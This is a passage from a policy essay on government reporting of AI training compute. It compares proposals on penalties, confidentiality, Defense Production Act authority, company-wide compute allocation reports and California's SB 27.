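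A domestic office can probably rely on the cheaper methods: comparing the figures in every report, asking for provider records when something looks odd, and auditing a few randomly chosen runs each year. A government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty would need much stronger proof, because it couldn't question the rival's engineers or send in auditors whenever it liked.

### Sanctions for false and missing reports

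The IAPS researchers want sanctions for missing and inaccurate reports but don't say how large they should be. The 2024 Commerce draft would have relied on existing rules for surveys of the defence industry, which let BIS inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. If a company doesn't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and then ask a federal court to enforce it.

The penalties are much weaker. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply faces a maximum fine of $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The invented run used 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at $2 an hour, so a $10,000 fine would equal the cost of six minutes of training. The prison term is a more serious threat to an executive, but prosecutors would have to prove that the failure was deliberate. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is also a crime under general US law. A court dispute over a subpoena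 could also easily outlast a 60-day run.

The draft added no penalties of its own. In *Commerce Prepares For An AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* (2024), the law firm Winston & Strawn doubted whether the draft would have "significant bite". California's SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million, the cost of ten hours of the invented run. Legislators had reduced the maximum from $10 million.

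Penalties also have to be large enough to make up for how rarely an office will catch a false report. If it catches one in ten, a $1 million fine costs a dishonest company an average of $100,000 per false report. A fine proportional to the cost of the run would work better. If the fine were 10% of the computing cost, the developer in the example would risk about $14 million, while a small company with a cheap run would risk much less.

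Honest mistakes need different treatment, because a compute figure can be 30% wrong without anyone lying. SB 53 exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, and a compute rule could do the same. The developer that listed the wrong number format and corrected it the next day should pay no fine. If it had left out 46,000 chips and kept denying it until a technician came forward, it should pay the full fine, and the executive who signed the report should be held personally responsible.

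## Secrecy, security and the burden of reporting

Three months after IAPS published its list, McKernon and colleagues cited it but recommended against much of it, advising governments not to collect detailed information about a developer's hardware. But they propose a registry that would collect several facts about the model that IAPS wants to exclude from reports.

| Item | IAPS | McKernon and colleagues |
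| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of compute | Yes | Yes |
| Training time | Yes | No |
| Number and type of chips | Yes | Yes, but as a weaker recommendation |
| Networking | Yes | No |
| Location | Yes | No |
| Provider | The company whose chips trained the model | Any cloud company that runs the finished model |
| Total speed of the clusters | No | Yes, for training and for running the model |
| Number of parameters and training tokens | No | Yes |
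| Architecture | No | A general description, with the number and types of layers |

Both proposals aim to collect only what governments need and to keep trade secrets safe, so they mainly disagree about which facts are dangerous.

### The case against hardware details

McKernon and colleagues give four reasons for leaving hardware details out: the details would help attackers, governments are bad at keeping secrets, developers would resist, and policymakers would gain little in the short term.

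#### Help for attackers

The danger of physical attack comes mainly from the location entry. McKernon and colleagues argue, without explaining how, that the type and number of chips could also make it easier to break into a particular data centre and copy a model. The type of chip might tell a hacker which drivers and management software to search for flaws, but most large clusters use Nvidia chips, so a hacker could usually guess it. The number of chips is even less useful, because an intruder needs a password or a software flaw whether the cluster has 20,000 chips or 60,000.

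Their substitute, the total speed of the clusters, doesn't hide much either. They prefer it because it avoids "revealing sensitive details about specific hardware configurations", but anyone who reads 6 × 10^19 operations per second can convert it to 60,000 H100s, or about 12,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs at their 8-bit speed. They would also have developers name the cloud provider, which is more useful to a hacker than a chip count.

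In an alarm report, the test results are far more sensitive than the hardware details. A spy who stole a report about a model that can break into water utilities would know which model to steal next, even if the developer had left the chip entry blank.

#### Leaks from government

The evidence that governments lose sensitive data is much stronger. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, discovered that hackers based in China had been copying its files. The breach affected 22.1 million records. They included millions of fingerprints, as well as security-clearance forms in which applicants describe their relatives, debts and past addresses.

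McKernon and colleagues also mention a nun and two pacifists who got into a US site holding 100 tons of enriched uranium and stayed for several hours, though that is weak evidence about the safety of a database. As counterexamples, they cite two programmes that store dangerous information securely, one for nuclear materials and one for high-risk chemical plants. The chemical programme is no longer a good example, because CISA disclosed in June 2024 that an intruder had entered the programme's online system that January and might have seen companies' security plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data.

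A central file of compute reports would attract foreign intelligence services because one break-in would expose every leading developer. But it would be much easier to protect than the personnel system, which thousands of officials across the government needed to use. Fifteen companies filing four times a year would send 60 reports a year, which a few officials could read on computers with no internet connection.

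Stolen compute reports also lose their value faster than stolen fingerprints, which remain a problem for life. A planned finishing date, for example, is worthless once the model is released. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a rival could match a two-year-old run of 2 × 10^26 operations with about 6 × 10^24, so the old figure would be little help in catching up. The office could therefore delete the exact figures after two years and keep rounded ones for studying trends.

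The bigger weakness is how the IAPS scheme distributes reports within government. Its working group for biological weapons would include 17 offices, including those that belong to every group. If each one received the full report, a thief could target the office with the worst security. The IAPS researchers recognise that some details need not go beyond the coordinating office or the lead agency. The compute report should be among those details, since an expert on pathogens doesn't need to know the number of chips.

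#### Resistance from developers

McKernon and colleagues expect developers to resist questions about hardware especially strongly because secrecy about hardware gives them a competitive advantage. In their comments on the 2024 Commerce draft, the trade associations objected to the frequency of the reports, the hours of work and the use of email, but not to counting chips. This is only weak evidence against that expectation, because the draft didn't list chips among its topics.

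Europe is a better test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a form for recording the days of use of each type of chip. They may have found this easier to accept because they keep the answers in their own files until the AI Office asks for them.

Companies also have reason to resist because officials might use the data for other purposes. The law firm Skadden warned clients that the Commerce reports could inform future export controls on AI models (Egan, Simon and colleagues, in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*). Congress could ban such uses, but a ban would also limit what an alarm office could do. The IAPS researchers list export controls among the possible responses to a dangerous capability. Allowing officials to use a report for export controls only if the model had a dangerous capability would reassure companies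 while preserving that option.

#### Little immediate use

This is the best of the four arguments, but it applies to only some of the items, such as the street address and the details of the network, which an alarm office usually does not need. The office needs the number and type of chips to check the compute figure. In the Ohio case, this information showed that the developer had left out the number format.

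The registry may need these checks less than the alarm office does. It would hold entries for finished models that are about to go on sale, and officials could ask for the chip details later. They could also compare a model's compute with its parameters and tokens, but that would require the developer to reveal the model's size, which IAPS wanted to avoid.

### What a rival could work out

For most language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Anyone who knows two of these can calculate the third. For a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 3 × 10^13 tokens:

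active parameters ≈ 2 × 10^26 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 1.1 × 10^12

So the model uses about 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. If the compute figure could be 30% wrong in either direction, the range is about 0.8 to 1.4 trillion.

The IAPS form leaves out the datasets, which presumably includes their size, so a thief would have to find or guess the number of tokens. Some developers publish it. Otherwise the thief could use the ratio of tokens to parameters in other models. If r is that ratio, then

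active parameters ≈ √(compute ÷ 6r)

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens per active parameter. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would imply a model with 920 billion active parameters at Meta's ratio and 290 billion at DeepSeek's. Without the token count, a fairly good estimate of the number of active parameters therefore becomes one that could be wrong by a factor of three.

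Detail that makes a report more useful to officials also makes it more useful to a thief. Suppose 1.6 × 10^26 of the operations went on the main run and the rest on reinforcement learning. The formula works properly only for the main run, for which it gives 890 billion parameters. A thief who had only the total would get a parameter count 25% too high, an error that an itemised report would remove.

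Keeping architecture off the form still protects most of it. A competitor could not tell from the number of active parameters how many layers the model has, how it chooses which parts to use for each token, or what made it better than the previous version. It could not build the model from that number, but it could estimate what the model costs to run. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a million tokens take 2.2 × 10^18 operations. An H100 at 40% utilisation needs about an hour and a half for that, which costs roughly $3 at $2 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because generating text usually uses chips less efficiently. Even so, a competitor could compare a rough estimate with the developer's prices to judge how far the developer could afford to cut them.

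The other entries also reveal things about the company. For the Iowa run, a competitor could make these inferences:

| What the report contains | What a competitor could infer |
| --- | --- |
| 130 million chip-hours | The run cost about $260 million at $2 an hour |
| Chips, days and operations | The engineers achieved 43% utilisation |
| Compute for each stage | Reinforcement learning took 20% of the total |
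| The planned finishing date | When to expect a new model |

The share spent on reinforcement learning is probably the most valuable of these to a leading competitor, because it shows where the developer thinks the next improvements will come from. Cost and utilisation would surprise a competitor less, since companies hire each other's engineers and buy many of the same chips.

### What confidentiality law covers

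The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records, but its Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The IAPS researchers want it to cover developers' reports. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the exemption protects business information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under a promise of privacy. Most compute figures would meet that test, but a total that the developer had published would not.

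The exemption still leaves some work for the company. Officials decide each request separately and normally have to release any parts of a document that aren't exempt. A requester who disagrees can sue. This may be why three trade associations asked Commerce to address the matter directly. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024), from a group of computer and internet companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for an exemption from FOIA requests, while SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024) asked whether there would be one.

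Commerce had already offered stronger protection. Its draft in the Federal Register would have made all the information confidential under the Defense Production Act, which bans publication unless the President finds that withholding the information would harm the national defence. A company would have had to trust the President's judgement, but not argue over every request.

The IAPS researchers also mention Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, a category that the Department of Homeland Security manages. It shields records from FOIA requests and from most sharing outside government. But it covers information that companies submit voluntarily, so it would not suit a mandatory compute report. Regulators also can't use protected information as the basis for enforcement, so they could not fine a developer for a false figure in a protected report. The category would work better for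 a data-centre owner who volunteers a list of its security weaknesses.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires everyone who receives the information to respect trade secrets and protect the data with adequate cybersecurity. Authorities must also delete data they no longer need. These duties are broader than the American exemption, which governs only what the government releases on purpose. Protection against hackers still depends on the security of each office that holds the data.

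The European form partly addresses this by giving the many national authorities less precise figures than the AI Office. The AI Office gets the compute, the number of tokens and the total number of parameters, each to at least two significant figures. National authorities get the order of magnitude for compute, one significant figure for tokens and a range for parameters. In the example, a national authority would see 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^13 tokens and more than a trillion total parameters. If 10^26 covers anything from 10^26 to 10^27, the formula gives between 0.5 and 6.7 trillion active parameters, a range too wide to help a competitor much.

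Ranges make reports harder to check. An official who knew only that the Ohio run took between 10^26 and 10^27 operations could not have noticed that utilisation was 77%. The coordinating office therefore needs exact figures, while the agencies it alerts can usually use ranges.

#### Sending the reports

The draft would have had companies email their quarterly notices to Commerce, which neither side liked. SIIA points out that encrypting an attachment does little good if the sender emails the password separately and a hacker can read the inbox. It suggests an online portal like one that CISA runs for software companies, with the data in an isolated system that makes copying difficult. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which supports the reporting duty, also asks for an encrypted file-sharing platform. A secure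 system for submitting notices would be cheap and would do more to prevent theft than removing the chip count from the form.

#### Public registration

McKernon and colleagues would keep their registry confidential, except that members of the public could look up whether a model was registered. Businesses would face fines for using an unregistered model. Developers would have to register a model only if it passed one of several thresholds, such as 10^26 operations, so competitors could infer from a listing that the model had passed at least one. This small loss of secrecy seems worthwhile because it would let customers help enforce registration.

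### The hours of work

Commerce estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which gives 333 hours each, or 83 hours for each quarterly report.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls 333 hours the maximum for each company, but it is the lowest average the estimate allows. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000 on average. The Commerce Department also thought there might not yet be any companies that would have to report, so the estimate was evidently rough.

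All three trade associations say the estimate of the work is too low. CCIA writes that it "vastly underestimates" the work, and the Chamber reached a similar view after surveying its members. None gives its own figure. The Chamber explains that the work could add up because a company would need answers from the people who manage its computers, build its models, test them for dangers and forecast how much computing customers will want, as well as from lawyers.

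Even if Commerce underestimated the hours by a factor of ten, reporting would cost these companies little. At an assumed $150 an hour, 3,330 hours would cost about $500,000. The Ohio run cost $144 million in chip time, so for a company that did one such run a year, reporting would add about a third of 1% to that cost. The Center for AI Policy also considers the costs minimal compared with those of training large models. The stronger complaint is that reporting takes up the time of the few engineers who know the answers, who are often the same people who keep the run going.

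The compute items would take up only a small part of those hours. A developer already has invoices, chip logs and a training budget, but it has to write up its security measures and red-team results for the report. Chaudhry would have made that write-up much longer by requiring the raw data from red-team tests, profiles of the testers, and a report within a week whenever a model showed unforeseen dangerous behaviour. A company that wanted less paperwork would save more work by resisting those requests than by leaving out the number of chips.

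#### How often to report

CCIA and SIIA ask for reports once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants them only once. Reporting twice a year could work because each notice covers the next six months, but annual notices would leave half the year uncovered. A company that filed in April could start a run in November and finish it in January, and the government would not hear of it until the following April.

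CCIA also wants developers to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer the government's questions. The extra time is harmless if the run is five months away. But if a company gave notice in July of a run planned for September, its answers could arrive after the run had begun. The 60-day Ohio run could finish within the time the developer had to reply.

Some of the associations' other requests would save work without any loss to the government. They ask whether a company must report the same cluster every quarter if nothing has changed. The draft's introduction says that a simple notification would be enough, but the rule itself doesn't make this clear. They also ask for one standard method of counting compute. This is a good idea, but companies shouldn't choose the method. CCIA and SIIA favour the one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose guidance leaves out abandoned branches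 of a project.

#### Open-source projects

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argues that the burden would fall hardest on open-source projects, where many people contribute informally and it may be unclear who owns the model. This is a fair objection to the questions about who possesses the weights, since anyone can download them once they are public. It is a weaker objection to reporting compute, because a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million in rented H100 time, and whoever pays for that has the means to file a report. The think tank would rather base the duty on a model's performance, but open-source developers would still have to do the paperwork, and they would have to test the model to find out whether they had to report it.

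### Whether the Defense Production Act allows it

Commerce based its draft on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The section lets the President obtain information and require reports to administer the Act. Commerce had mostly used it for surveys of single industries, and its last survey of the AI industry was in 1994.

At a House hearing in December 2023, before the draft appeared, Representative McMorris Rodgers said that President Biden's order was a step towards a "permission based approval process". Saif Khan of the Commerce Department replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). The draft later supported Khan's description, because it required companies to answer questions but not to get approval to train their models.

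Other critics said the President had no authority to demand the information. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told lawmakers that the order would let the government watch an entire industry for risks unrelated to production, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), an advocacy group, called the rule an abuse of emergency powers and objected to "ongoing and indefinite" reporting.

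The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* finds most of these arguments weak. It considers two of them legally dubious: that the Act is about production, not restriction, and that AI is not a national emergency. It takes the objection to continuing reports more seriously. Earlier surveys recorded an industry at one moment, whereas the AI reports would have continued as long as a company trained large models. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data would "intrude inappropriately" on people who own and work in American businesses. His remark doesn't bind a court, but it shows that doubts about the power predate the dispute over AI.

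Section 705 covers reports and record-keeping and sets no limit on how often the government may ask for them, which gives Commerce a reasonable case. The case is stronger for a count of chips than for the results of tests for biological weapons, because surveys under the Act commonly cover production, supply chains and technology. Commerce argued, however, that the defence industry has to prepare for biological threats. The draft listed the test results among its topics but left out the chips, so it relied on the Act mainly for the questions that fit it less well.

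No court settled the matter, because President Trump revoked the order before Commerce finished the rule. The dispute continued in a different form in 2026, when Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The threat was probably based on Title I, which lets the President make companies prioritize government contracts. Lawfare explains that Biden's order makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't apply to AI, but doesn't make every demand lawful. This partly supports companies that feared a reporting duty would lead to stronger demands, though the power to prioritize contracts comes from a different part of the Act and didn't depend on anyone having filed a report.

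Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) noted that they were due to expire on 30 September. A House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend them to 2031, but nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. A reporting duty that depended on section 705 would have been at risk each time the powers were about to expire.

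The Center for AI Policy supported the Commerce draft but urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. That would answer the objection about authority and let Congress decide how long officials may keep the figures and what else they may use them for, neither of which the draft specified.

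## Reporting all of a company's compute

A compute report describes one training run, but an AI company's chips do much else. Suppose the Iowa developer owns or rents 200,000 H100s in total. During the 90 days of the run, it uses them like this:

| Use | Chips | In a report on the run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The declared training run | 60,000 | Yes |
| Experiments with new training methods | 30,000 | No |
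| AI agents that write code and run experiments | 30,000 | No |
| Eight smaller models of about 8 × 10^24 operations each | 20,000 | No |
| Serving customers | 40,000 | No |
| Safety research and checks for misuse | 10,000 | No |
| Idle | 10,000 | No |

The developer devotes 140,000 chips to making better models, and the report covers 60,000 of them. The agents' work doesn't count as training, because writing code doesn't change any model's weights. The smaller models are all below even the European threshold of 10^25 operations. The experiments may matter most in the long run, since they help the developer find methods that need less compute.

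If the developer started no large run in the next quarter and used those 60,000 chips for experiments, it would have no run to report, although it might be developing AI just as fast.

A compute allocation report would show this change. It covers everything a company's chips did in a period, such as a month, and breaks the total down by use.

### The November 2026 proposals

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, wants leading companies to slow, or "pace", their work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that, as the first step, companies report how they allocate their compute and outside auditors check the reports. He says he has medium confidence in the argument.

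Lifland argues for counting all compute mainly because delaying large training runs doesn't stop a company from finding better methods. If a government blocked such runs for six months, a company could collect improvements in the meantime and apply them all at once when the block ended. Someone could also steal the unused methods during the block. Lifland calls this build-up a "software overhang", and a limit on all research computing would reduce it.

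He also argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on knowing what all the chips are doing, because a company could do the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. Auditors would therefore have to confirm that the chips they can see did what the company claims and that the company has no others.

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how companies could produce the reports. A company would start by logging every job in GPU-hours, with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Other entries would depend on the job:

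- For research, the log would link to the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any agents or further jobs that it started.
- For customers' use of a model, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trained on the exchange.
- For the company's own use of a model, it would record the same things and link to any research jobs the model launched.
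- For monitoring, it would record the model, the number of tokens and which jobs it was watching.

The company would then convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100-hours, and publish the conversion rates. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, and the internal use of AI to help with either. A job that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capabilities work.

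Finally, the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen give two invented examples, one for a company with no limit on its research and one for a company that has moved compute to other uses:

| Use | No limit | After the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the company later trains on the results | 2% | 1% |
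| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They add the first two rows together, so capabilities work falls from 66% to 20%.

The company would also randomly select about 30 of its other research projects to describe, with larger projects more likely to be selected. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities work, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30), though someone would still have to recognise it as capabilities work from the description.

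#### How accurate the shares would be

Dean and Larsen think this basic version isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, but this is a projection, and nobody has measured the error in practice. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

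How much a 6% error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Larsen and Dean consider capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very fast progress driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most about 16%. Either error is small enough to distinguish a company at 66% from one at 20%, but the larger one would make a 15% cap hard to enforce.

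Shares can also mislead even when they are accurate. A company that devotes 66% of its 100,000 chips to capabilities research uses 66,000 chips, while one that devotes 20% of its 400,000 uses 80,000. The second company looks more restrained but uses more chips for this research. Officials would need each company's total compute as well as the shares, especially under a policy like the hard cap on total compute for internal research that *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends.

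### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support SB 27 and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of its sponsors. In *Analyzing SB 27*, they write that the bill covers developers that have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months. These developers would also report what their models can do and the results of employee surveys, including how much AI speeds up the staff's own work.

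The reports are a small part of the bill, which would also cap the share of compute that goes to frontier research and make developers wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

| Date | What would begin |
| --- | --- |
| 1 April 2027 | The research cap and the waiting period |
| July 2027 | The Office of Emergency Services' power to set other limits, or a minimum share of compute for safety |
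| 1 October 2028 | Independent verification of the reports |

The cap would therefore apply for 18 months before anyone outside the company had to check the figures. Lifland and colleagues consider this too slow, and add that the state would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. But the penalties could reach $1 million or a percentage of global revenue that the bill leaves blank, whichever is greater, per violation per day.

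#### Letting developers choose how to count

SB 27 measures compute in operations, and Lifland and colleagues object that it lets each developer choose how to count those operations. A developer could pick the method that makes the share of its compute used for research look smallest, and a developer with many types of chip would have more methods to choose from.

For example, suppose a company does research on 50,000 A100s and serves customers with 20,000 H100s. An A100 has about 0.3 times the H100's 16-bit peak speed and, unlike the H100, can't speed up by using 8-bit floating-point numbers. These are three ways to count the operations:

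| Method | Research share |
| --- | --- |
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 43% |
| Each chip's fastest floating-point speed, with 8-bit numbers allowed | 27% |
| Operations performed, if research runs at 40% of the 16-bit peak and customer service at 20% | 60% |

Under a 30% cap, the company would comply by the second method and break the law by the other two. The state could prevent this by publishing one table of chip speeds and making every developer use it. The choice of table would still favour some companies over others, but all of them would know the rules in advance.

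#### Small models

Lifland and colleagues' biggest concern about the bill's design is that the cap and the waiting period apply only to models above 10^25 operations, so companies could avoid much of the law by using smaller models for their research. In the Iowa example, the eight smaller models might fall outside the cap, even though they use a tenth of the company's chips. A law meant to cover a company's whole research effort would then have the same gap as a threshold for single runs.

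The bill also faces political obstacles. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Cost to companies and customers

Reporting all of a company's computing takes more work than describing one training run. Companies would have to classify thousands of jobs and explain their choices to an auditor. SB 27 would also require 12 reports a year, and trade associations thought the four in the 2024 Commerce draft were too many. Even so, a company that needed 20 extra staff at $400,000 each would spend $8 million a year, less than 1% of the $1 billion in research spending that brings a company under the bill.

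The limits that the reports are meant to support could have far greater drawbacks than the reports themselves. Customers in Dean and Larsen's example get more than twice as much computing after the move, but they wait longer for better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these drawbacks in an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Moving compute from customers to safety research reduces customers' service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Moving it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time but delays the better service that new models would bring.

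In Gan's main simulation, development at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers this to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did about as well or less than one percentage point better.

These numbers depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces the danger, so they can't show whether a cap is worthwhile. They do support a serious argument against SB 27's cap, which is that a minimum share for safety research might achieve nearly as much. To enforce that minimum, officials would mainly need an accurate figure for safety research, which is the hardest figure on the form to define.

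### What competitors and auditors would see

An allocation report reveals less about any single model than the IAPS form does, but more about a company's plans. If the share of compute a company used for capabilities rose from 50% to 70% in March, competitors could guess that it had started a large training run. The IAPS researchers wanted their reports kept confidential, whereas Dean and Larsen's would be public.

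The log behind the report is even more sensitive. It would link to the code and datasets for every research job, so a thief who got into it would have a guide to the company's entire research programme. IAPS left datasets and training techniques off its form to avoid this kind of risk. Dean and Larsen's log would also include customers' conversations, except where the company has agreed not to keep them, so auditors might be able to read private messages.

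*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential. It proposes giving independent auditors deep, secure access to them so they can report whether a company's claims are true. It describes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of a system to continuous checks that could withstand deception. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, so under his proposal a company could also show an auditor the exact shares and publish only ranges.

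But *Frontier AI Auditing* also finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. This makes SB 27's 2028 date for verification more understandable, because there might be too few qualified auditors to do the audits well if the state required them in April 2027.

### Safety or capabilities

Suppose researchers train a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. The model becomes less likely to give dangerous advice and better at programming. Dean and Larsen would count the whole project as capabilities research. They admit that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many borderline cases.

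Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capabilities work than too little. They point out that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but they reject it partly because companies should be free to use the rest of their compute for safety. If their definition proves too hard to apply, they would consider removing the exemption for narrow safety work. This would make the reports easier to check, but under a cap it would force safety projects to compete with capabilities research for the same compute.

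The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warned in August 2026 that regulators would find it very difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators do and most research is probably a mixture. It suggested requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from the compute they set aside for safety. A company would then gain little by secretly doing capabilities research with that compute, since its competitors would benefit too. But researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods, which would make their work less relevant to the systems that need it.

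If officials only want to know how a company uses its chips, the company could report mixed projects on a separate line. A cap makes this harder, because each mixed project must either count towards the limit or not.

#### Disagreement about caps

People who want to slow AI development also disagree about whether research compute is the right thing to limit. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally. Elifland and romeo (2026), responding to him in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think research compute caps are about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but expects "very good objections" to its main provisions, and reports that the pseudonymous commentator Roon worries about limits based on a share of compute.

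The AI Futures Project also sees a weakness in a constant cap, which would slow development most when AI systems are less capable. The group thinks extra time would be more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous but can also help with safety research.

Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, and that many of the proposed methods are flawed. What the reports need to include depends on the policy. A cap requires the share of compute that goes to research, while a ban on using new models internally requires a record of which model each research agent runs on. Dean and Larsen's log contains both, but a monthly summary of compute shares would provide only the first.

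### Two reports for two questions

The office that learned of the threat to water utilities would have gained almost nothing from knowing that the developer spent 64% of its compute on capabilities research. But a regulator who wants to know whether the developer is speeding up needs figures for the whole company, because a report on one model leaves out most of the relevant work.

| Question | Report on one run | Allocation report |
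| --- | --- | --- |
| Which other models should officials test first? | Helps, if it gives the compute for each stage and the dates | Little help |
| How much computing would a rival need to copy this model? | Gives a starting estimate | Little help |
| Is the company putting more computing into development? | Shows only the declared runs | Yes, if it gives totals as well as shares |
| Has the company kept a promise to slow down? | Only if the promise concerned large runs | Yes, if an auditor has checked it |
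| Could the company have hidden a large run? | Little help | Helps, if the auditor can account for all the chips |

The last row covers a case that checks on single runs miss. If a company has enough chips for a large run but says it used them to serve customers, a verified allocation report would show whether that was true.

A company that kept Dean and Larsen's log could use it for both reports. To describe one model, the company would add up the chip-hours of the jobs that contributed to it, then use the number format and utilisation to calculate the operations. Officials couldn't build an allocation report from reports on single runs, because in the Iowa example those would leave out 70% of the company's chips.
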